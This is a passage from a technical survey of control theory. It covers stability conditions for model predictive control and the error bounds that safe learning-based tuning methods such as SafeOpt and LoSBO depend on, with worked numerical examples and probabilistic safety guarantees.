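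Without a terminal set, the controller can steer Plant B into a state from which no permissible plan exists. Suppose the hard limit is |x| ≤ 3 and the horizon is one step. At x = 2.5, the command −1 leads to 2.75, which is permitted. From 2.75, the lowest state the actuator can reach is 3.125, so the optimiser returns nothing. With the terminal set |x| ≤ 2, the controller would have rejected the start at 2.5. An implicit constraint prevents the same failure by restricting the starting states to those from which the optimal plan ends in the terminal set anyway.

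This argument concerns hard limits and solvability, and does not show that every stable MPC loop needs a terminal constraint. Mayne accepts a long horizon as another way to ensure stability. He also explains why the process industries, the largest users of MPC, mostly omit the terminal constraint. They avoid all hard limits on the state, because an effect missing from the model could leave the optimiser without a solution, and the controller would then need a recovery mechanism. They use soft limits instead, where violations are penalised but allowed. Mayne says it "makes no sense" to keep other hard state limits and omit only the terminal one.

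In his 2015 paper, Mayne criticizes his own field. Robust MPC plans for every disturbance within a bound, and stochastic MPC plans for random ones. In both, the planning problem grows with the number of disturbance sequences it has to cover. If the disturbance has two extreme values per step, a ten-step plan has to cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. Mayne describes a modest process-control problem as having 150 state variables, 50 commands and at least 50 limits on outputs. Even ordinary MPC can plan only about ten steps ahead on a problem of that size. One stochastic proposal, which samples several thousand disturbance sequences, would give the problem roughly 100,000 constraints.

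Maintenance is another obstacle. In the car industry, experts can spend years on one controller that goes into many vehicles. A chemical plant has many different processes, and the people who maintain the controllers are not MPC specialists. They need predicted trajectories that they can compare with what the plant does, but a robust planner that optimises fixed commands may predict a very wide spread of trajectories. Mayne would rather run ordinary MPC with tightened limits and choose the amount of tightening offline, by extensive computation.

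He also objects that some stochastic MPC theory requires a terminal cost that seems to amount to knowing a stabilising controller for the whole state space in advance, something "that model predictive control was intended to avoid!"

The two papers are consistent. Mayne defends conditions that a designer can work out beforehand for ordinary MPC, and criticises proofs that require solving a problem too large to handle during operation.

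Theorists on the other side of the argument agree that many users skip terminal conditions. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, attribute this to the difficulty of the offline design. Köhler and colleagues add that a wrongly designed terminal set, or a neglected model error, can itself make the problem unsolvable. None of these papers includes a count of installations, and an industrial survey that Köhler and colleagues cite dates from 2003, so it remains unclear how common the omission is today.

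### A long horizon instead

If practitioners leave out terminal conditions and their plants run well, theory ought to explain why. The leading explanation is that a long enough horizon does the same job. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets out the argument. Without a terminal cost, one cannot expect the optimal cost to fall by the full price of each step, so the proof settles for a fraction α of it:

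V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − α·ℓ(x, u), with α > 0.

To find α, the designer needs a controllability condition. For each horizon K up to N, the optimal cost from x must be at most γ_K times the cheapest possible single step at x. In other words, bringing the state under control must not cost much more than being in that state for one step. The best estimate is then

α = 1 − (γ_N − 1)·∏(γᵢ − 1) / (∏γᵢ − ∏(γᵢ − 1)),

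where the products run from i = 2 to N. If the γ's stay bounded, α approaches 1 as the horizon grows, so some finite horizon is always enough.

For plant B with no terminal cost and a state small enough that the actuator limit has no effect, γ₂ = 2.125 and γ₃ = 2.53. For N = 3 the formula gives α ≈ 0.28, which proves stability. For N = 2 it gives −0.27, which does not prove stability, but the controller applies u = −0.75x and the resulting loop x⁺ = 0.75x is stable. At each step, the optimal cost falls by about 0.6 times the stage cost. The formula cannot show this because it must hold for every plant with the same γ values, including worse ones. Köhler and colleagues give this as one reason why loops are often stable at much shorter horizons than the theory requires.

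The prediction horizon needed for a stability proof can be much longer than the one needed for stability. Köhler and Allgöwer compared the two for four connected water tanks, a standard test case with a control step every 3 seconds. The tanks are stable without control, but MPC with too short a horizon can destabilise them. A simple bound required more than 600 steps, or half an hour of prediction. A sharper analysis, with extra weighting and 20 commands applied from each plan, still required at least 132. Köhler and Allgöwer then had the controller optimise 5 steps and add the predicted cost of 25 more under a known local controller, which gave a stability proof with 30 steps in all. Linearising the model showed that 1 optimised step and 8 added ones already made the loop stable, though perhaps only from a small region.

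Köhler and colleagues point to examples in which lengthening the horizon makes a stable loop unstable while the horizon is still too short for the theorem to apply. An engineer who lengthens the horizon a little after a good trial may therefore destabilize the loop.

### Which conditions are easier to check

Near a fixed operating point, the designer can calculate the terminal conditions by linearising the model, computing a linear quadratic regulator, using its cost as the terminal cost, and shrinking the terminal set until the linearisation error no longer matters. The calculation has to be repeated or generalised if the operating point changes. It fails for a car, whose linearised model cannot be stabilised because a car cannot move sideways. Mayne adds that no one can reliably compute the usual terminal sets, which have flat faces, for large problems.

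The long-horizon conditions place no requirements on the controller, which makes them easy to adopt but harder to verify. In their simplest form, they must hold at every state, which rules out hard state limits and most unstable plants. They fail for Plant B with its limited actuator, for example, because no finite γ covers all horizons from states with |x| > 2. A local version guarantees success only from a limited region, and a larger region requires a longer horizon. To keep the problem solvable without a terminal set, one can assume that from every permitted state some command leads to another permitted state. Grüne calls checking this "in general a very difficult task".

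Verification can be quick for linear plants. Köhler and colleagues report that computing sufficient horizons for a range of settings took about 12 seconds for a chain of masses, springs and dampers with twelve state variables and one command. For nonlinear plants with many state variables, they list the lack of automatic tools for verifying the conditions as an open issue.

*A missing link between nonlinear MPC schemes with guaranteed stability* (2015) shows that a terminal set and cost designed for MPC with terminal conditions can be used to compute a sufficient horizon for MPC without them. Checking the horizon this way still requires a terminal design, but the running controller doesn't use it and stays simple. When a terminal design is possible, its conditions are usually easier to check. When it isn't, a long horizon is often a reasonable choice, but the designer may not be able to tell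 whether the stability theorem applies.

### A terminal cost that need not be a Lyapunov function

Recent work weakens the terminal conditions themselves. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, drop the terminal set and ask much less of the terminal cost. One of their examples is

x⁺ = 2x + u, with step cost u².

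The stage cost penalises only the command, so without a terminal cost the optimal command is always zero, and the state doubles at every step, however long the horizon is. Grüne and Zanon prove that adding a terminal cost ax² stabilises the loop for any a > 0, if the horizon is long enough.

The size of a determines how long the horizon must be for stability. With a = 0.1, a one-step horizon gives x⁺ = 1.82x and a two-step horizon gives x⁺ = 1.47x, both unstable. A three-step horizon gives x⁺ = 0.97x, which is just stable. The decrease condition in the standard proof requires a ≥ 3.

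The theorem relies on a storage function λ, which is related to a Lyapunov function and accounts for cost the plan can postpone. If the terminal cost plus λ never drops below some fixed value, the state ends up near the equilibrium, and a longer horizon brings it nearer. If the sum is also zero at the equilibrium and never negative, and the optimal cost meets a further condition on how fast it grows, the state converges to the equilibrium exactly.

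λ is usually unknown, but Grüne and Zanon write that its slope at the equilibrium can be computed and that the designer can add a steep enough quadratic term, choosing its constant, for example, from closed-loop simulations. In linear problems with quadratic costs, some constant always works. But a simulation that settles down does not prove that the chosen constant is large enough, so a designer who relies only on simulations is using a theorem to guide a heuristic. The same applies to choosing the horizon, since one of the available estimates is, in their words, "very conservative".

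### When the model is learned

A computer can check all these conditions on a learned model as easily as on a physics-based one, but conditions that hold for the model may not hold for the plant. For plant B, with an estimate of 1.5 and p = 8/3, the third condition fails whenever the true coefficient exceeds 1.5, which leaves no margin for underestimating it.

If the engineer knows that the estimate is off by at most δ, the condition can cover every coefficient within δ of the estimate. The worst case under u = −x is then x⁺ = (0.5 + δ)x, and p must be at least 2/(1 − (0.5 + δ)²).

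| Largest error δ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p | 2.67 | 3.13 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 10.5 | none |

The calculation is as easy as before, but it needs δ, and getting a reliable δ from data is a separate problem.

The shifting argument also assumes that the plant arrives exactly where the model predicted, and a larger p does not remove this assumption. If the plant lands 0.1 away and the controller continues with the old commands, plant B multiplies the error by 1.5 at every step. At the end of a ten-step plan the error is 0.1 · 1.5⁹ ≈ 3.8, which puts the state far outside the terminal set |x| ≤ 1. A new plan may still exist, but the proof no longer guarantees one. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information*, by Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden, describes this loss of both recursive feasibility and stability guarantees under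 a persistent disturbance, and modifies the terminal conditions to handle it.

Robust versions require the local controller to keep the state in the terminal set for every disturbance within the bound. They also tighten the limits used in planning to leave room for the error. As with plant A, the state settles near the equilibrium instead of converging to it exactly. Predictive safety filters, which use such plans to check another controller's commands, need the same error bound.

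### The safe controller that learning starts from

Theories of learning during operation have a counterpart to the local controller κ. The plant needs a controller while the estimates are still poor, and these theories often assume that a safe one is available.

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) studies a linear plant with unknown coefficients and random disturbances. While it learns, the controller must respect each limit at every step with at least a stated probability. Its regret is its extra cost compared with the best linear controller that knows the plant and obeys the same limits. The paper proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, whereas earlier work on plants with several state variables had reached the power 2/3. Over a million steps,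 ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

The first assumption is that, with no control input (u = 0), the plant is stable and respects the limits with some margin. If that is false, a known linear controller with the same properties is enough. The paper calls a known stabilising controller "a standard assumption" in the field and notes that earlier safe-learning work also required it to respect the limits with a margin. Another assumption is that an upper bound on the size of the true coefficients is known.

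The algorithm depends on the safe controller in every learning phase. At the start of each phase, it computes the behaviour that would be best if the uncertain estimates turned out favourably. It then mixes this with the safe controller's estimated behaviour until the mixture satisfies the limits even under pessimistic estimates. If the safe controller isn't actually safe, there may be no such mixture.

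Plant B is unstable without control, so the engineer has to supply a controller. The law u = −x stabilises the plant if the true coefficient is between 0 and 2, and knowing that it lies in this range already requires some knowledge of the model error. Respecting the limits requires more than stability. If the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the actuator limit is ignored, the state in the long run exceeds 1 in about 0.2% of steps when the coefficient is 1.5, and in about 7% when it is 1.9. The controller stabilises the plant in both cases, but if the permitted share is 5%, the assumption holds only in the first.

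An assumption can be standard in the literature without holding for a given plant. If a theorem assumes that a stabilizing controller is already available, an engineer whose plant has run for years under an old controller can check that assumption against the plant's records. For a new unstable plant, someone has to design the first stabilizing controller, and the theorem about learning applies only after they have succeeded.

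## Error bounds computed from data

The robust designs in the previous section need a bound on the model's error, such as the largest error in plant B's coefficient. A linear plant has only a few coefficients to bound. With a learned nonlinear model, the error can differ from state to state, so the bound has to vary too, small near the data and larger away from them. Gaussian processes are often used to compute such a bound.

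### The Gaussian process and its band

A Gaussian process (GP) starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the values of the unknown function f at x and x′ should agree. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

which is 1 when the two points coincide and close to 0 when they are more than about three lengths ℓ apart. From measurements y at N points, the GP computes a mean μ, which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ:

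μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and those points, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the engineer assumes.

Suppose we have one measurement, y = 1 at x = 0, and λ = 0.01. At x = 0 the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.10. At a distance of ℓ they are 0.60 and 0.80, and at 3ℓ they are 0.01 and 1.00, which is almost the same as the starting guess of 0 ± 1.

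The formula for σ does not contain the measurement y. If y had been 5, the mean at x = 0 would be 4.95 and the band would have the same width. A surprising measurement widens the band only if the engineer refits the kernel.

It is tempting to read μ ± 2σ as a 95% band, but that reading applies to one x at a time, and a controller needs the bound at every x at once. It also treats f as a random draw from the functions that the kernel describes, whereas the plant has one fixed f. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, therefore use a factor β for which

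|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − η,

where only the measurement noise is random. With λ no larger than 1, one such factor is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/η) ).

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as measurements accumulate. The bound holds throughout data collection, even if earlier results determine where to measure next.

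B is an upper limit on ‖f‖, the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The first section introduced this norm as an approximate measure of how rough f is. With the single measurement above, R = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the second term of β is 3.7. If B = 10, then β = 13.7, and the band at a distance of ℓ is ±10.9, whereas β = 2 would give ±1.6. An engineer can calculate the second term, but most of the band's width in this example comes from B.

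A simple family of functions shows how hard B is to judge. For the kernel above, a bell-shaped bump exp(−x²/(2s²)) of height 1 and width s has a norm that satisfies

‖f‖² = s² / (ℓ√(2s² − ℓ²)).

A bump of width ℓ has norm 1. The norm rises to 1.3 at width 0.75ℓ and to 2.4 at 0.71ℓ. At 0.70ℓ the expression under the root is negative, and the function has no finite norm. The bumps of width 0.71ℓ and 0.70ℓ look almost identical on a plot, but no value of B is large enough for the narrower one.

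With a valid B, the band can support a closed-loop guarantee. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, learn an unknown curve inside an otherwise known plant, then find two straight lines through the origin that enclose the whole band. Standard robust control can design a single controller that works for every curve between these lines, so the resulting guarantee holds with at least the probability that the band contains the curve. The band has to shrink to zero width at the origin, because otherwise the lines would become arbitrarily steep. An engineer who knows that the curve passes through the origin can build this into the kernel. They also note that earlier work of this kind lost its guarantees by using heuristic bands, though their own method assumes that B is known.

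### Lipschitz bounds and bounded noise

Another way to get an error bound does without kernels and probabilities. The function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for all x and x′, so it never changes faster than L per unit of x. If no measurement error exceeds E, each measurement yᵢ at xᵢ gives

yᵢ − E − L|x − xᵢ| ≤ f(x) ≤ yᵢ + E + L|x − xᵢ|,

and at each x the engineer uses the tightest of these limits. With L = 2, E = 0.05 and samples 0.1 apart, the nearest measurement is within 0.15 of the true value even halfway between two samples. Control engineers have long used this approach under the name of set membership identification.

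If L and E are correct, the bound holds with certainty, and the noise need not be random or independent. But even many measurements at the same point may not reduce the error below E, because the noise could be the same each time.

### What finite data show about roughness

Suppose an engineer measures plant B's own motion, x⁺ − u, without noise at intervals of 0.1 from −1 to 1, and every sample lies exactly on the line 1.5x. The true plant could still have a triangular bump of height 1 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.5. The bump rises by 1 within 0.05, so its slope is 20. It is zero at both of those points, so it changes no measurement. But at x = 0.45, the controller u = −x would send the state to 0.675 + 1 − 0.45 = 1.225, outside the limit of 1.

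Taking ten times as many samples does not rule out such bumps, because one of height 1 still fits between samples 0.01 apart if its slope is 200. More samples help only together with a limit on the slope. If the engineer knows that the difference between the plant and the line never changes faster than 10 per unit of x, samples 0.1 apart limit that difference to 10 · 0.05 = 0.5. This uses up the whole disturbance bound w̄ = 0.5. Samples 0.02 apart limit the difference to 0.1 and leave 0.4 for the gusts.

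Data can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. Two measurements prove that the slope reaches at least (|y₁ − y₂| − 2E)/|x₁ − x₂| somewhere between x₁ and x₂, which rules out any smaller value of L. They cannot rule out larger values, because the function could always be steeper between the samples.

The same holds for the RKHS norm, which, as the first section explained, samples can bound only from below. Wenzel and colleagues also give a version of the noise-free bound in which the data reduce what B still allows:

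|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²).

As before, s is the smoothest function through the samples, and P(x) is a computable factor. If B = 10 and ‖s‖ = 8, the root is at most 6. The data rule out B = 7, because the true norm is at least 8, but they cannot show that B = 10 is large enough.

An upper bound must therefore come from knowledge about the plant. A hidden bump of slope 20 is implausible for the temperature of a large water tank, but may well exist for a robot leg that touches the ground somewhere between two samples.

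### How SafeOpt works

The choice of B has direct consequences when a learning algorithm selects which experiments to run on a physical plant. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best controller settings in few trials, using a GP model of performance as a function of the settings. If each trial runs on hardware, the algorithm must also avoid settings that would damage the hardware. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, requires the performance f(θ) of the settings θ to be at least a threshold h in every trial. It starts from one or more settings that the engineer knows to be safe.

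Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the GP to all trials so far and compute μ(θ) ± βσ(θ) for every candidate. Intersect this interval with those from earlier rounds. Call its ends low(θ) and high(θ).
2. Add θ′ to the safe set if some θ already in the set satisfies low(θ) − L·|θ − θ′| ≥ h.
3. Mark the potential maximisers, the safe settings whose high(θ) is at least as large as the best low value in the safe set.
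4. Mark the potential expanders, the safe settings from which a good result could bring new settings into the safe set.
5. Of all marked settings, try the one with the widest interval.

Safety depends on the second step. If low(θ) is below f(θ) and L is correct, then f(θ′) cannot be below h. If β is too small, low(θ) may be above f(θ), and the algorithm may try an unsafe setting that it has classified as safe.

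*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller, starting from its initial settings. Researchers have since used variants of SafeOpt to tune other robots and deep brain stimulation.

### Replacing β with a constant

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of used a heuristic in place of the computed β. The value was 2 in the quadrotor work and one other implementation, and 3 or 4 in others. The early formulas for β were often so conservative that the algorithm could not explore. With a constant β it can, and several groups report good results, but the safety theorem no longer applies. An engineer also cannot find the right constant by trial and error, because each error would be an accident of the kind the algorithm is supposed to prevent.

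Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a known norm of 10. They drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed in 27% of the data sets. The failure rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions and compared the constant β = 2 with the formula for three values of B. The true norm was again 10, and the formula's permitted failure probability was 1%. The last column shows LoSBO, their own alternative.

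| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (true) | B = 20 | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never got started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.018% |
| Runs with a safety violation, average | 3.95% | 0.859% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a safety violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance (best possible = 100%) | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%, but the rate on the worst function was over 13%. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function, not to the average, and an engineer with one plant doesn't know which of these functions it resembles. The functions were artificial and depended on a single setting, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a real tuning run would fail. They do show that an invalid bound can cause violations even when everything else is correct.

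The table also shows why practitioners chose small constants. Nearly a third of the runs never started when B was set to the true norm, and more than two thirds never started when it was set to twice the true norm. Overestimating B to be safe can therefore make the algorithm useless. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) still recommend overestimating B when no bound is available, though they acknowledge that exploration may be slower. They write in the abstract that the method needs "only mild smoothness assumptions" and a safe starting point, but explain in a later remark that the confidence factors depend on known upper bounds for the norms.

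Other recent papers state the assumption explicitly. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound on the norm of every component of the plant's dynamics. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm itself is known and calls its smoothness assumption standard.

The bound can also fail if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues used a kernel length scale four times too long, violations occurred even though B was the true norm for the correct kernel. They report two conflicting figures for how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unclear.

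### Real-β-SafeOpt

The most direct fix is to compute β from the formula. Fiedler and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Real-β-SafeOpt, and it is the one in the table's three B columns. Computing β this way restores the proof but still requires B.

Fiedler and colleagues looked for ways to derive B, the bound on the norm, from what an engineer might know. Mathematicians can express the norm as the limit of a growing series of lower bounds, as a weighted sum of squares, or as an energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These expressions give some intuition for the norm, but none lets an engineer calculate B from facts about a motor or a valve. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, they therefore conclude that SafeOpt's safety in practice cannot be ensured as long as it depends on such a bound.

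### LoSBO

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, changes only SafeOpt's second step. After a trial at θ with the measured performance y, it adds every θ′ for which

y − E − L·|θ − θ′| ≥ h.

The proof is that the true performance at θ is at least y − E and can fall by at most L·|θ − θ′| between θ and θ′, so it is still at least h at θ′. The GP is now used only to choose which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel or a badly chosen β may waste trials but cannot make them unsafe, so the engineer can tune β freely.

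Tuning plant B's gain shows what this demands of L. Let u = −gx, ignore the actuator limit, and start at x = 1 without a disturbance. Then x⁺ = (1.5 − g)x, and the sum of x² over a long run is

cost = 1 / (1 − (1.5 − g)²).

The performance f is the negative of the cost. Suppose a cost of up to 3 is safe, and the engineer knows only that g = 1 is safe.

| Gain g | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
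| Cost | 1.33 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| Change in cost per unit of gain | 1.8 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 49.9 | 5,000 |

The loop becomes unstable at g = 0.5, and the cost becomes infinite. Where the cost is at most 3, its slope is at most 14.7, so L = 15 is valid for LoSBO here. With E = 0.1 and a measured cost of 1.33, the algorithm may change the gain by up to (3 − 1.33 − 0.1)/15 ≈ 0.10, so it may try gains between 0.90 and 1.10. The best gain is 1.5, and LoSBO needs at least five trials before it may test it, even if the noise happens to be zero.

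An engineer who estimates the slope from a few trials around g = 1 would get about 1.8. With L = 1.8, the algorithm would accept gains down to 0.13, where the deviation grows by 37% at every step.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that LoSBO's L and noise bound are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. They also point out that performance is least smooth near the edge of stability. Fiedler and colleagues agree that trials on the plant cannot supply L, because the trials would have to be safe before L was known. They suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

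In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. The absence of violations in the LoSBO column is therefore expected when the proof's assumptions hold, and it does not show how well engineers can choose L. The high final performance is more informative, because there is no proof that LoSBO explores well. SafeOpt's argument for reaching the best safely reachable setting does not apply to LoSBO, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO gets stuck in some cases.

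In controller tuning, the noise bound E has to cover everything that makes two runs with identical settings score differently, including gusts and tyre temperature as well as sensor error. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Fiedler and colleagues used twice the true bound in their experiments. With the exact bound, a safe setting just above the threshold could still produce a measurement below it, which might trigger an emergency stop on a real machine.

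### LoSBO on a test vehicle

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari et al., 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety limits and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. The algorithm proposes settings, and the car drives one lap of a test track with them, which gives a measure of tracking performance and one value for each limit. Each limit has its own L and E, and a setting counts as safe only if it passes the test for every limit.

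In simulation, the method did about as well as a version of SafeOpt that handles several limits. In simulation and on the real car, it improved the initial controller without the car leaving the track or breaking any other limit. Menn and colleagues describe this as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type algorithm. They mention earlier work that used safe Bayesian optimisation to tune a single parameter on a race car and reported some violations.

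The car result is evidence that the method is practical and not overly cautious. It is weak evidence that the chosen constants were valid, since a car can complete every lap safely even if L is too small. Menn and colleagues require that practitioners be able to judge whether an assumption is realistic for the application, but do not claim to have proved the assumptions. They suggest choosing L from a sensitivity analysis or simulation data. A value taken from a simulator is valid for the car only if the simulator's response is about as steep as the car's at the settings where driving becomes dangerous.

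### Estimating the norm from random functions

Tokmak and colleagues keep the GP band and estimate B from data. After every trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernels, so its norm is easy to calculate. The algorithm discards some of the largest norms as outliers and uses the largest remaining one as B. With their settings, it can discard just under 80. The estimate also replaces L, because a bound on the norm limits how fast a function can change. To keep B from becoming too large, the algorithm can also estimate separate norms for small regions around the trials.

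By the theorem, with 99% confidence, B is at least as large as the true norm with 90% probability. With the usual 1% failure probability for the band, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 · 0.99 ≈ 89%. This guarantee is much weaker than SafeOpt's 99% when B is valid.

The theorem also needs a new assumption, that the norm of the true f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The computer draws the random functions from a distribution with a limited number of kernels and a limited range of weights, but the plant does not come from that distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one never has access to nature's probability space, and that their method essentially treats f as random.

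Wenzel and colleagues object to this treatment for many control applications, where f is fixed but unknown. The objection matters in practice because a probability over many functions is an average. In the table above, B = 2.5 met the 1% target on average but missed it by a factor of 13 on the worst function.

In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low twice, well within the permitted 10%. But the test functions were also random sums of kernels, like the ones the algorithm generates. The experiments on simulated robots are a harder test, because the robots' performance need not be a sum of kernels. Tokmak and colleagues trained controllers in simulation, then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander task, and let the algorithm correct the controllers. It improved all six without a violation. SafeOpt with a small guessed norm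 often crashed, and with a large one it mostly explored little or stopped early. On a real pendulum, the method tuned two controller gains in 30 trials, all of them safe. These results support the method as a heuristic that adapts B to the data, but they don't show that the assumption behind the 89% holds for any of these systems.

The extrapolation method of Wenzel and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, needs no random functions. They compute ‖s‖² on finer and finer grids of samples, fit the curve

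‖s‖² ≈ c₁ − c₂ · hᵇ,

where h is the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample, and take √c₁ as the norm. The extra smoothness that they assume justifies the form of this curve. Besides noise-free samples, the method needs safe access to the function everywhere, which rules out tuning a car on a track. It suits a controller that copies a slow MPC law, since an engineer can compute that law at any state without touching the plant. Even then, a narrow enough bump between the finest samples would go unnoticed, and only the smoothness assumption gives a reason to extrapolate.

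### What an engineer could judge

| Repair | Assumption removed | What the proof needs instead | Could an engineer judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | None, but it replaces the constant β with a computed one | B, a matching kernel and L, as in the original theorem | L sometimes; B hardly ever |
| LoSBO | B and the matching kernel | L as before, and a hard limit E on the noise | Often, with a trusted physical model |
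| Norm from random functions | B and L chosen in advance | f resembles a random draw from the generated functions | No physical fact corresponds to it |
| Norm from finer grids | B chosen in advance | Noise-free samples and extra smoothness | Noise-free access yes; smoothness partly |

LoSBO's assumptions are the easiest to discuss with someone who knows the machine, because L and E have physical units. Engineers still can't read L off a data sheet, and how well they can judge it depends on what else they know. In the gain example, the limit of 14.7 doesn't depend on plant B's coefficient of 1.5. Any linear loop with a single state that starts at 1 and has a cost of at most 3 must shrink the deviation to 0.82 of its size or less at every step, and this alone limits the slope to 14.7. An engineer who has good reason to believe the plant is linear with one state can therefore calculate L without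 measuring the coefficient. If the engineer has overlooked friction or a second state, the calculation gives the same number, with no indication that it is wrong.

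## Probabilistic guarantees and statistical tests

A guarantee of the form "safe with probability at least 1 − δ" is incomplete unless it states what is random. Suppose someone proves that plant B stays within |x| ≤ 1 with probability 99%. The remaining 1% can mean very different things to an engineer who uses the controller every day, depending on what is random.

| What is random | What a 1% risk means when the engineer repeats the run |
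|---|---|
| The recorded data | If the data were misleading, the same controller may fail every time |
| The starting state | Some starts always fail and the others never do |
| The disturbance | Each run carries a fresh risk |
| The plant | One plant in a hundred may fail every time |
| The algorithm's random numbers | Repeating the design on the same data may give a different controller |

For instance, in the Gaussian process bounds that Fiedler and colleagues use, only the noise in the data is random. Many guarantees combine several rows of the table.

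### Runs without a failure

The calculation that the first section applied to 300 clean steps also works for whole runs. If a run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, n runs in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 this drops below 5% once p exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the risk of failure per run is about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. With one failure in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

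The 95% confidence level applies to a test of one controller. If an engineer tests twenty controllers, each with a risk of 1%, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%. The limit on risk is therefore valid only for a controller that the engineer chose before the test.

This calculation does not depend on how the controller was designed, so engineers often offer clean test runs as evidence for heuristics. But this evidence assumes that the starting conditions and disturbances in operation follow the same distribution as those in the test. For example, three hundred clean flights on calm days do not bound the probability of failure in a storm.

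### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of recorded errors into a bound on the next one, whatever the shape of their distribution. The engineer records one error for each of n calibration runs, for example the largest disturbance in the run. For a coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, with

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and 95% coverage, k = 0.95 · 100 = 95.

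The proof uses the rank of the new error among all 100 errors, 99 from calibration and one from the new run. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, this rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The new error is at most the 95th smallest calibration error exactly when its rank is 95 or lower, which has probability 95%. Independent runs from one distribution are always exchangeable.

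On plant B, as on plant A, the disturbance is x⁺ − 0.5x while |x| ≤ 1. If the 95th smallest of the 99 runs' largest disturbances is 0.42, the next run's disturbance stays below 0.42 with probability 95%. This is within the bound of 0.5 used in the invariance proof, so a run that starts inside the limits stays inside them with probability at least 95%. This holds even if the disturbances within a run depend on each other, because each run contributes only its largest one.

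This 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new runs. In 44% of calibration sets of this size, the computed bound covers fewer than 95% of future runs, and in 2.5% of them it covers fewer than 90%. An engineer who calibrates once and then operates for years would prefer a statement about that one bound. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use a version that separates the two sources of randomness. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the bound covers at least 1 − α of new runs. The price is a higher rank,

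k = ⌈(1 − α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))) · n⌉.

For n = 1,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%, this is the 939th smallest error, while the simple rule uses the 901st.

### The scenario approach

Conformal prediction bounds an error, and the scenario approach applies similar reasoning to the design. The engineer draws K random scenarios, each a possible future with its own model coefficients, starting state and noise, and looks for commands that keep the system within its limits in all of them. A theorem then bounds the probability that these commands violate a limit in a new scenario from the same distribution.

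If the commands were fixed before the scenarios were drawn, the bound is the formula for clean test runs with K in place of n. If the optimiser used the scenarios to choose the commands, it may have fitted the commands to them, so the bound has to be weaker and depends on how many of the scenarios would be enough on their own to produce the same commands.

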